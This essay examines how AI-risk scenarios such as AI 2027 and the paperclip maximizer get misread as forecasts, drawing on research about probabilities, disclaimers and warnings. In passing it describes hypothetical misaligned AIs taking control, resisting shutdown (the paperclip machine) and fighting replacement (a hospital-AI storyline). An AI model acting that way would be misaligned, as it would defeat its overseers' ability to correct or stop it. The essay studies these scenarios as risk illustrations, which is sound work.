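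In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and gets an AI that does what its makers want, although it has only a few months to check this. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that humanity "barely got by" in this version and that very few people might still end up holding power.

### What its authors claimed for it

On its website, *AI 2027* calls itself its authors' "best guess" and says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also describes itself as one of many possible futures, and the original edition warned that "much of this is guesswork". By its authors' account, it was partly a forecast, so readers were partly right to treat it as one. But they needed to know which parts were predictions and how confident the authors were in them.

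Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to describe what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, and then filled in details it knew were improbable. The story had to give the AIs a particular goal, for instance, and Lifland recalled putting the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thought it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone after taking control, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. A reader could finish the race ending without guessing that the authors were so unsure about its last step.

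AI 2027 includes a happier ending partly because its team feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. However, the two versions share every event until October 2027, so readers can tell that the team was unsure how the story would end, but not that they were also unsure when it would happen.

Lifland also described a problem with choosing the likeliest event at every step. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always picks the likeliest event will leave it out every time. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is:

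1 − 0.97³³ = 0.63, or 63%

A story made only of likely steps can therefore be unlikely. The team tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks the story probably still included too few surprises. Leaving them out may also have made the story too fast, because a war or a strict new law could delay AI by years, and few other surprises could bring it forward by as much.

### The most likely year and the middle year

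Much of the later confusion came from two ways of summarising uncertainty about a date. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the point by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In this invented example, a forecaster spreads 100% across all the possibilities, including that the event never happens:

| Year | Chance of the event in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
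|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 16% | 42% |
| 2029 | 12% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46%, with no single year above 12% | |

The mode is 2027, which has the highest chance of any year, at 18%. The median falls in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can correctly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 82% chance that the event won't happen that year.

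In forecasts about new technology, the most likely year (the mode) often differs from the median. An event can't happen earlier than today, but it can be delayed for decades, and the possibility of long delays makes the median later without affecting the mode. In ordinary speech, people use "most likely" to mean "probably", so a listener who hears that 2027 is the most likely year may think the forecaster would bet on it at even odds.

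A reporter can also describe a change of mind that never happened. If the forecaster cites the mode (2027) one year and the median (2029) the next, a reporter who compares the two will report a two-year delay, even though the numbers in the table haven't changed.

In April 2025, one of the scenario's authors replied to *Comments on AI 2027*, an online critique, and explained that the whole team considered 2027 roughly the most likely year for a "superhuman coder", a milestone the story places in March. Each author gave at least about a 20% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, gave nearly 50%, with a median of early 2028. So even the author with the shortest timeline thought it slightly more likely than not that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder.

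### From a title to a headline

The confusion began in the week of publication. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called the scenario a "forecast" in the headline and "a detailed fictional scenario" in the article. Both descriptions were fair, but people who saw only the headline missed the second.

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He added that the team's estimates had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario. People disagreed about whether he was giving up a prediction or repeating what he had always thought. On 22 November the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

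News headlines seem to have treated the AI 2027 scenario as a forecast. In January 2026, after the group behind it released a new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's headline claimed Kokotajlo had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", which is wrong even about the story, where people survive until 2030. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

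The AI Futures Project replied on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists the articles' errors. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a date the new model gave when each input was set to its median, which is a different kind of number. They also attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the website was displaying Lifland's inputs. The group accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

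The same post records the authors' medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks:

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
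| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Guardian correctly reported that the forecasters had moved their dates back. Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. But the years they considered most likely moved less, and in the AXRP interview Lifland still put his at about 2028 or 2029. The forecasters had moved some probability from earlier years to later ones, which "delays timeline" makes sound like a change to a schedule.

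### The date moves back again

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The earlier date gave anyone who had concluded in January that the authors had abandoned 2027 a reason to reconsider.

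In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their scenario with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%. They thought the chapter on automated programming had held up very well, but the chapter in which China puts all its AI companies into one national project had not. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

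On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The scenario places this milestone in August of that year. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that the scenario does not reach until five months later.

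The subtitle of this update is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text adds the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The group began stating this condition clearly only in August, after noticing that some members had been forecasting what would actually happen and others what would happen if technical difficulty were the only obstacle. A reader who understands modes and medians can still misread a forecast by missing a condition like this.

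If the milestone arrives in 2027, it will count in the authors' favour, because they gave it a much higher chance than most people did. But it will not show that the rest of the story is right, because the automation of AI research is compatible with either ending and with many others that nobody has written.

### Did the authors invite the misreading?

Critics argue that *AI 2027*'s authors had primed readers to treat the scenario as a forecast. *Comments on AI 2027* calls the title "very odd", since by the authors' own estimates their warning would probably be "falsified immediately before it is needed". Yudkowsky later complained that the title would sacrifice credibility in 2027 for short-term gains.

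The author who replied to the critique in 2025 explained why the story kept its 2027 date. The team started with 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median at the time. When his median moved to 2028, changing the story would have been a lot of work, and 2027 still seemed about as defensible. The author sympathised with the worry about credibility and thought that perhaps the team should have lengthened the story.

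The scenario did include many warnings. According to one box on the website, the climb from a good AI engineer to a superintelligence, which takes a year in the story, could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. When the author asked what had made the scenario seem confident, the critic conceded the point and changed "confident" to "precise". The distinction is useful because an author can write a precise story while thinking it will probably not happen. Precision also makes claims about the future easier to check. Because the authors had committed to numbers, they could grade themselves in public.

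The critics still have the stronger argument about the title. Readers saw "2027" every time anyone mentioned the scenario, but they had to open boxes and footnotes to learn what the year meant. AI 2027 also advertised its authors' record as forecasters, which is a reason to trust a prediction but has little bearing on an illustration. Lifland now agrees that the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had expected. Kokotajlo has said that of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which has no year in it, would have been better than the one they chose.

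Nobody knows how much of the attention came from the year in the title. A duller title might have misled fewer people, but it might also have reached fewer. Lifland told AXRP that the response was far larger than he had thought likely, and that many people moved in the right direction by taking seriously that AI could advance quickly.

The group had learned something from this by its next project, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. They explain in their announcement that the full title includes "Plan A" because the scenario is "a recommendation, *not* a prediction", although the title still includes a year.

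### Paperclips in a list of dangers

Readers can also mistake a scenario for a forecast when it appears beside dangers that governments prepare for. The Associated Press story that listed paperclip factories with a pandemic and a nuclear war correctly called the factories a thought experiment, but a hurried reader could reasonably assume that someone is predicting the factories too.

This case is milder than *AI 2027*. The paperclip scenario has no date or probability, so no missed date can discredit it. Readers are more likely to find it silly and take the pandemic scenario less seriously as well.

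### "Business as usual" in climate science

Climate scientists had a similar problem long before *AI 2027*, with a scenario that has no plot. RCP8.5 is one of four pathways that researchers developed around 2010 so that different climate models could use the same assumptions. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and 8.5 was the highest of the four. The researchers meant the pathways to cover a wide range of futures and did not assign them probabilities.

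In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 had been intended to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Many scientists, policymakers and journalists, they said, were instead presenting it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. Emissions that high would require the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters thought that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, while RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate flooding or crop failure could be sound about the effects of those emissions and still mislead anyone who took the result as a forecast.

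Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who built the pathway, share some of the blame, as *AI 2027* does. In 2011 they described it as a kind of business-as-usual case, with a large population and slow improvement in energy efficiency. Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in 2020, pointing out that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it and arguing that it was still useful for studying the period up to the middle of the century. But a close match over 15 years is weak evidence about 2100, particularly because the pathway's later decades depend on a huge expansion of coal.

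The newest set of climate scenarios leaves out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the set for the next international comparison of climate models, concluded that such levels had become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The set still includes a high-emissions scenario, but with lower emissions than SSP5-8.5.

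RCP8.5 has become implausible partly because cheap solar power and climate policies changed the outlook, which doesn't mean it was always implausible. The retreat from it is therefore partly good news and only partly a correction. Similarly, if a warning about AI leads people to act and the disaster does not come, the warning may look foolish to anyone who heard it as a forecast.

### When the date passes

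A forecaster who puts the most likely year in a title should usually expect to look wrong. In the invented example above, there is a 74% chance that 2027 ends without the event. For one *AI 2027* author, who gave the event a 20% chance of happening by then, the figure was 80%.

Many people worry that failed predictions will discredit the whole subject of AI risk, and this worry appears in *AI 2027*. In the race ending, people who warned about AI become "the butt of jokes" because the disasters they predicted have not occurred, and the AI takes over shortly afterwards.

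Other fields also have examples of failed predictions. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that the dates of 48 had already passed. More than 40% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck argued that failed predictions damage trust in climate science, but they did not measure trust.

Researchers who study disaster warnings have measured how false alarms affect people's responses to later warnings, with mixed results. In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with an electric shock, cancelled it, and found that they reacted less strongly to the next threat. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked people to use a series of forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Participants trusted the advice less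 and followed it less often when it had produced more false alarms, but a small difference in the number of false alarms had no significant effect.

Evidence from real emergencies is less consistent. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared areas with different false alarm rates and estimated that a rate one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths from a tornado by between 12% and 29%. A standard deviation measures how much areas typically differ. Other differences between the areas might explain part of the effect. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states, the actual false alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. People did not know the rate, and thought the warnings were more accurate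 than they were. After two hurricanes threatened South Carolina in 1996 but came ashore in North Carolina, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the false alarms had little influence on residents' decisions about whether to evacuate.

These tornado studies suggest that one missed date would reduce trust somewhat, but much less than the story of the boy who cried wolf implies. They are only a rough guide to AI. People in Oklahoma have seen what a tornado does, so they have a reason to keep listening after a false alarm. Nobody who warns of human extinction can point to an earlier warning that came true. But people in the studies had heard dozens of false alarms, while most of the public has heard few dated predictions about AI, if any. Trust would probably fall most among people who follow the subject closely and among opponents looking for a reason to dismiss it.

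Some loss of trust would also be deserved, and how much depends on what the forecaster claimed. Suppose that a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic equally likely to be right about AI. The forecaster gives a 45% chance that some milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives 5%. If the year passes without it, the forecaster had given that result a 55% chance and the sceptic 95%. The listener should now put the chance that the sceptic is the better guide at:

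0.95 / (0.95 + 0.55) = 0.63, or 63%

That is a modest change from 50%. But suppose the listener had misheard the forecast as near certainty, a 95% chance that the milestone would arrive. The forecaster would then seem to have given the actual result only a 5% chance, and the same calculation gives:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95, or 95%

The forecaster made the same prediction in both cases, and most of the damage in the second comes from the misreading.

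## Saying what kind of story it is and how likely it is

A speaker who does not want listeners to take an example as a near-certain forecast can say what kind of story it is and how likely the outcome is. But audiences often forget such labels, and a vivid story can influence them more than a probability printed next to it.

### What a label does

The obvious remedy is a label such as "this is fiction" or "this is a thought experiment". The psychologists Green and Brock (2000) tested labels in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, as part of their research on narrative transportation, the degree to which a reader becomes absorbed in a story. They measured absorption by asking readers how far they agreed with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

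Three of their experiments used a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some students read that it came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. Afterwards they answered questions about beliefs the story implied but never stated, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. The label made no consistent difference to how absorbed the students were or what they believed. In the third experiment, some students read that the story was a doctor's dream, and it influenced them about as much as the newspaper version influenced others.

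In the first experiment, about a third of the students misremembered whether the story was labeled fiction or nonfiction, or said they didn't know. Across the experiments, the most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact. So in a fourth experiment, which used a story about a boy and his dog starving on an iceberg, Green and Brock had students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before reading. This time 154 of 165 remembered the label correctly. The story still changed their beliefs about loyalty and friendship, and the label still had no effect.

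The more absorbed students did agree more with what the story implied. When asked to circle anything in the mall story that seemed false, they circled about 4 passages on average, while the less absorbed circled more than 10. This doesn't show that absorption caused the difference, but in the fourth experiment, students who had to look for difficult words while reading became less absorbed, and the story had less effect on their beliefs. An audience absorbed in an AI scenario may also be less likely to notice a weak step in it.

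These results are less discouraging than they look. A story can teach something about friendship whether or not its events took place, so readers had no reason to discard the lesson when they learned the story was fiction. Similarly, a speaker who tells the paperclip story wants to change what listeners think about goals and shutdown, but risks making them believe the details too.

*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) reports three experiments in which students picked up false facts from stories. Warning them that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did simplifying the stories, which should have left them more attention for checking. Students relied on the errors less when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still picked up some.

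A story may persuade readers even when they are told it is fake. *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion* describes an experiment with 186 people in which a story was persuasive whether its introduction presented it as non-fiction, fiction or fake. It was more persuasive when presented as fiction than as fake, apparently because readers became more absorbed in it.

An author can use a disclaimer to make clear what they are claiming, but they can't control what people believe afterwards. A disclaimer is still worth including because without it listeners can't tell an example from a prediction, and journalists have no caveat to quote. It will probably work better if the audience has to respond to it. For example, a speaker can ask "Am I predicting this?" before starting and wait for an answer. Reminders also belong next to the details most likely to mislead, as well as at the top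 of the page. The word "say" is one such reminder in "it releases a virus, say, or cuts off the power".

### Leaving the probability out

Climate scientists sometimes describe a course of events and deliberately give it no probability. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a "storyline" as a course of events that makes physical sense from start to finish and that has happened or plausibly could. The usual alternative is to run many climate simulations and turn the spread of results into probabilities. When scientists are deeply uncertain about the models themselves, those probabilities can look more exact than current knowledge justifies.

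A researcher might start with a real flood, then work out how much more rain the same storm would drop in a world two degrees warmer, and which streets and power stations would flood. The conclusion is conditional, since it describes the damage to expect if such a storm comes in that warmer world. The researcher doesn't have to say how often such storms will come.

Shepherd and colleagues argue that storylines make people more aware of risks, help them make decisions and guard against "false precision and surprise". Scientists can also write a separate storyline for each competing explanation of a change in the climate. The University of Reading, where Shepherd works, says this helps policymakers check that their plans would work under every plausible outcome. *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines*, a review by Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues (2024),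 says climate researchers increasingly recognise the approach.

An AI storyline could begin, "Suppose that a hospital depends on an AI system with a goal nobody intended, and the hospital's engineers try to replace the system. What could it do, and what would stop it?" A hospital can use the answers to find weaknesses in its defences, even if its managers disagree about how likely the situation is. This kind of storyline suits AI well because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability.

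However, the storyline method works less well for AI than for climate. Physics limits what a storm can do, so it also limits what a climate storyline can contain. Nothing comparable limits a story about a superintelligence, so its plausibility depends much more on the author's judgement.

Listeners who aren't given a probability may also supply their own. Dieckmann (2007), in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave 17 graduate students invented intelligence reports about possible terrorist attacks, without saying how likely the attacks were, and asked what range of probabilities would be reasonable. Some gave ranges of around 20% to 70%, while others gave ranges between 0% and 0.01%. The climate pathway RCP8.5 had no probability attached either, and many people assumed it was the expected future. A storyline is therefore most useful to people who have a plan to test. A general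 audience will want to know how likely the events are, and the speaker should tell them.

### Telling several contrasting stories

Telling several stories should stop an audience from fixating on one, if the stories really differ. *AI 2027* tells two stories that diverge only near the end, which makes everything before that point look settled. A better set might include a sudden takeover by a misaligned system, a gradual loss of power to systems that do what their owners ask, and a future in which people find the problem early and fix it.

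The drawback is that the audience's probabilities may add up to more than 100%, as those of Tetlock's political experts did. This happens easily when stories come one at a time, because a listener can ask whether each could happen without making any of the others less likely. Suppose that someone gives these answers about four outcomes, only one of which can happen:

| Outcome | First answer | After dividing by 1.5 |
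|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 30% | 20% |
| Gradual loss of power | 45% | 30% |
| Some other catastrophe from AI | 15% | 10% |
| No catastrophe from AI | 60% | 40% |
| Total | 150% | 100% |

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) describes how researchers make probability judgements more accurate with corrections of this general kind, which adjust the judgements to obey the rules of probability. But dividing by 1.5 assumes the person exaggerated the probability of every outcome by the same proportion. If they thought carefully about "no catastrophe" and got carried away by the takeover story, the correction will leave the probability of takeover too high.

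It is better to keep people's probabilities from adding up to more than 100% in the first place. The organisers of one forecasting tournament taught some participants to imagine more possible futures, and warned them about totals above 100% in the same lesson. In a classroom, a speaker can give each person 100 counters to divide among the stories, with one pile for "no catastrophe" and another for "something nobody has described". Once all the counters are placed, people can only raise the probability of one story by taking counters from another pile.

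### Putting a number beside the story

Stating a probability is the most direct way to say how likely something is, but readers then have to divide their attention between the story and the number. In Dieckmann's largest experiment, 305 adults in Oregon received an invented intelligence report about a possible bomb attack in Washington. Everyone read a summary, which gave the chance of an attack as about 5% for some readers and about 20% for others. Roughly half also read a narrative account of the evidence. All the participants then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

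| What people read | Average risk rating at about 5% | Average risk rating at about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| Summary and narrative | 4.99 | 5.28 |

With the narrative, a 5% attack seemed about as risky as a 20% attack did without it. A forecaster who says 5% has already taken the evidence into account, so readers who raise their estimate because of that evidence are counting it twice. Evidence the forecaster had not considered would be a reasonable cause for more worry. The narrative may also have made people pay less attention to the probability, since the gap between the ratings for the 5% and 20% attacks shrank from about 1 point to 0.3. That result is less certain, because each average comes from only about 75 people and the change could be due to chance.

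It seems safer to state a single probability beside a story as a percentage. *The Use of narrative evidence and explicit likelihood by decisionmakers* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009), a journal article from the same research, found that people reading a narrative made better use of a percentage than of a frequency such as "5 out of 100" or a phrase such as "highly unlikely". Asking listeners to imagine 100 futures is still a good way to show that one outcome is a special case of another.

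People who were less skilled at understanding and using numbers relied more on the narrative and less on the stated likelihood than more numerate people did. This was true even of educated readers. Slides from Decision Research, the institute where Dieckmann worked, describe a study of 58 people, 91% of them graduate students, who read about attacks with a 1%, 5% or 10% chance. The less numerate readers partly ignored these figures and judged the likelihood of an attack more by what they thought of the narrative.

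The general public will find numbers harder still. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical information, cites a national survey in which a quarter of Americans could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk, and three in ten could not convert 20 in 100 to a percentage.

People may understand a percentage without sensing how large or small the risk is. *The narrative bias revisited* reports that stories most strongly affected how people described a risk without numbers, while their probability ratings mostly followed the statistics. A listener might correctly repeat that a disaster has a 5% chance and still come away with a sense of great danger.

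The speaker can also put the likelihood into the story. If the speaker thinks the disaster has a 5% chance, the story should include some of the other 95%. It might say that engineers usually notice the problem during testing, that in other cases the system fails to escape, and that the disaster follows only when both protections fail. These studies didn't test this approach, but it gives accurate information to people who rely on the narrative.

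### What "very unlikely" means

Speakers who distrust percentages often use words such as "likely" instead. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave such words official definitions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood them. They showed 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered, and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey.

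One group saw no definitions, and another could open a table of them at any time. The figures below are the shares of readers whose whole range, from lowest to highest, fitted the official meaning.

| Term | Official meaning | Without definitions | With definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 40% | 42% |
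| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This was a strict test, since someone who thought "very likely" meant 85% to 99% counted as only partly right. Some of the sentences with "unlikely" contained double negatives, which may have confused people. But readers' best estimates often missed the official range as well, and the errors were always towards 50%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in 24 countries and 17 languages.

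Printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", was the remedy that worked best. This matters a lot when the risk is small. If a speaker thinks an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance and calls it "very unlikely", some listeners may assume the chance is many times higher. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain and calls it "very likely" will seem less sure than they are.

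### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Speakers sometimes leave out their doubts for fear of sounding like bad experts. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure was uncertain and could be "somewhat higher or lower".

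On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. Trust in the report's writers stayed the same with the range and fell slightly with the verbal statement. In later experiments, adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it did not make people see the number as uncertain either.

The researchers then worked with BBC News to show readers different versions of a real article. Some readers saw the unemployment rate given as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", while others saw only 3.9%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

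*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, concludes that "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". The experiments it summarizes do suggest that a speaker who wants to admit uncertainty should give a numerical range and avoid vague remarks such as "of course, it could be higher or lower". But the conclusion goes too far for forecasts about AI, because the experiments concerned facts about the past and present, such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India, and most of the ranges were narrow. A range of 1% to 50% for human extinction might make people think the expert knows nothing.

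### Experts who say 0% and experts who say 99%

AI researchers' personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)", differ so widely that a speaker who gives a number could make almost any claim sound expert by choosing whom to quote. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of about 50% for both Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, and Paul Christiano.

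The numbers do not all refer to the same outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, but the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. So "Christiano says 50%" is a poor answer to a listener who asks about extinction.

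*The Economics of p(doom)* took its figures from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Such a list can show that a view exists but not how common it is, since people without a strong opinion rarely announce a number. Averaging the figures doesn't show this either. If two experts say 1% and a third says 99%, the average is about 34%, which none of them believes.

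Surveys give a better idea of how opinion is distributed. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In one group, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In another group, the median estimate was a 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second question covers fewer cases, so its answer should not be higher, which suggests that many researchers do not have a settled figure. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

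The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. That is a reason to ask whether a confident sceptic has encountered the argument. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their knowledge may be a result of their concern. Experts who know the field well also disagree with each other. Christiano's estimate of the risk is much lower than Yampolskiy's or Yudkowsky's.

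Experts can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. Suppose that one thinks a superintelligence has a 90% chance of being built this century, a 10% chance of being misaligned if it is built, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Another thinks the chances are 10%, 90% and 50%. Both totals are the same:

0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

News that AI was advancing faster than expected would greatly raise the second expert's estimate but barely change the first's. Listeners who hear only "4.5%" can't tell what would change either expert's mind.

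A responsible report of expert opinion therefore names the outcome, gives the source and date, and shows how far people disagree. For example:

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Half said 5% or less, but more than a third said at least 10%. Some well-known researchers put the chance near zero, and others put it near 100%. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

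Speakers can then give their own estimate, as long as they say that it is theirs and identify the step of the argument it depends on most. If the estimate applies only to the next decade, or assumes that governments do nothing, they should say that too.

### One passage written twice

Here is a version of the paperclip story that invites a literal reading:

> In 2035, a paperclip company switches on the world's first superintelligence and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible. It locks out its engineers within a week. Within a year it has killed everyone on Earth and covered the planet with its factories.

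The date and the company make the story sound like a forecast, and it describes events as if they had happened. Adding "this is only a thought experiment" at the end wouldn't fix this, and an editor could cut it. In the version below, sentences that the argument needs make clear what kind of story it is. "Imagine" and "would" mark the machine as invented, and the mention of stamps shows that the choice of paperclips doesn't matter. The stated likelihood is for the broader risk, because no serious person expects the paperclip factories.

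> Imagine a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. Nobody expects to see this machine, but the example shows how a harmless goal could become dangerous. The machine would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while it was off. It would have the same reason if it made stamps. Researchers disagree about whether real AI systems will ever have goals like this and the power to act on them. In a 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5% or less. More than a third put it at 10% or more.

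## Whether to lead with extinction, and in what tone

The careful version of the paperclip story doesn't mention human extinction until near the end. A speaker could instead open with extinction, as Coxon did, or leave it out and talk about jobs. Most of the research on this choice comes from people who want an audience to act. A speaker who wants an audience to understand can still use that research, but has to check what each experiment measured.

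### The case for starting elsewhere

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction is a poor subject for getting the public involved, though they are not sceptical about the risk. They want enough public pressure to bring about regulation. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the policy organisation Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people on AI.

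Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. First, people avoid reminders of death and, when reminded of it, may defend the views they already hold. Second, people underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, so a story of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. Third, people engage most easily with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers admit that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no experiments showing that the ideas apply to AI.

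On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four randomly selected messages at a time and had to pick the most and least compelling. Everyone did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person.

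The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 300 times, and people picked it as best 120 times and as worst 45 times, its score would be:

(120 − 45) / 300 = 0.25

A message that people picked equally often as best and worst would score zero.

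The jobs theme had the highest average score, and the children theme also scored well. Existential risk had the lowest average. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics".

Forced choice has an advantage over ratings, because people who rate messages one by one can call them all very important. But it produces only a ranking, and some theme has to come last. If everyone found the jobs messages extremely compelling and the extinction messages very compelling, they would still choose jobs over extinction every time. The survey can't show that the extinction messages failed to persuade, because it didn't compare them with showing people no message.

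MaxDiff also measures only which message people find compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only had to choose between sentences. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore not lead to the most political action.

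The survey also did not test understanding. Three short messages can state that AI might end humanity, but they have little room to explain why. Listeners may be sensible to find the claim unconvincing without that explanation.

The results also don't fit the first psychological reason well. Weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, but messages about them did better than messages about existential risk.

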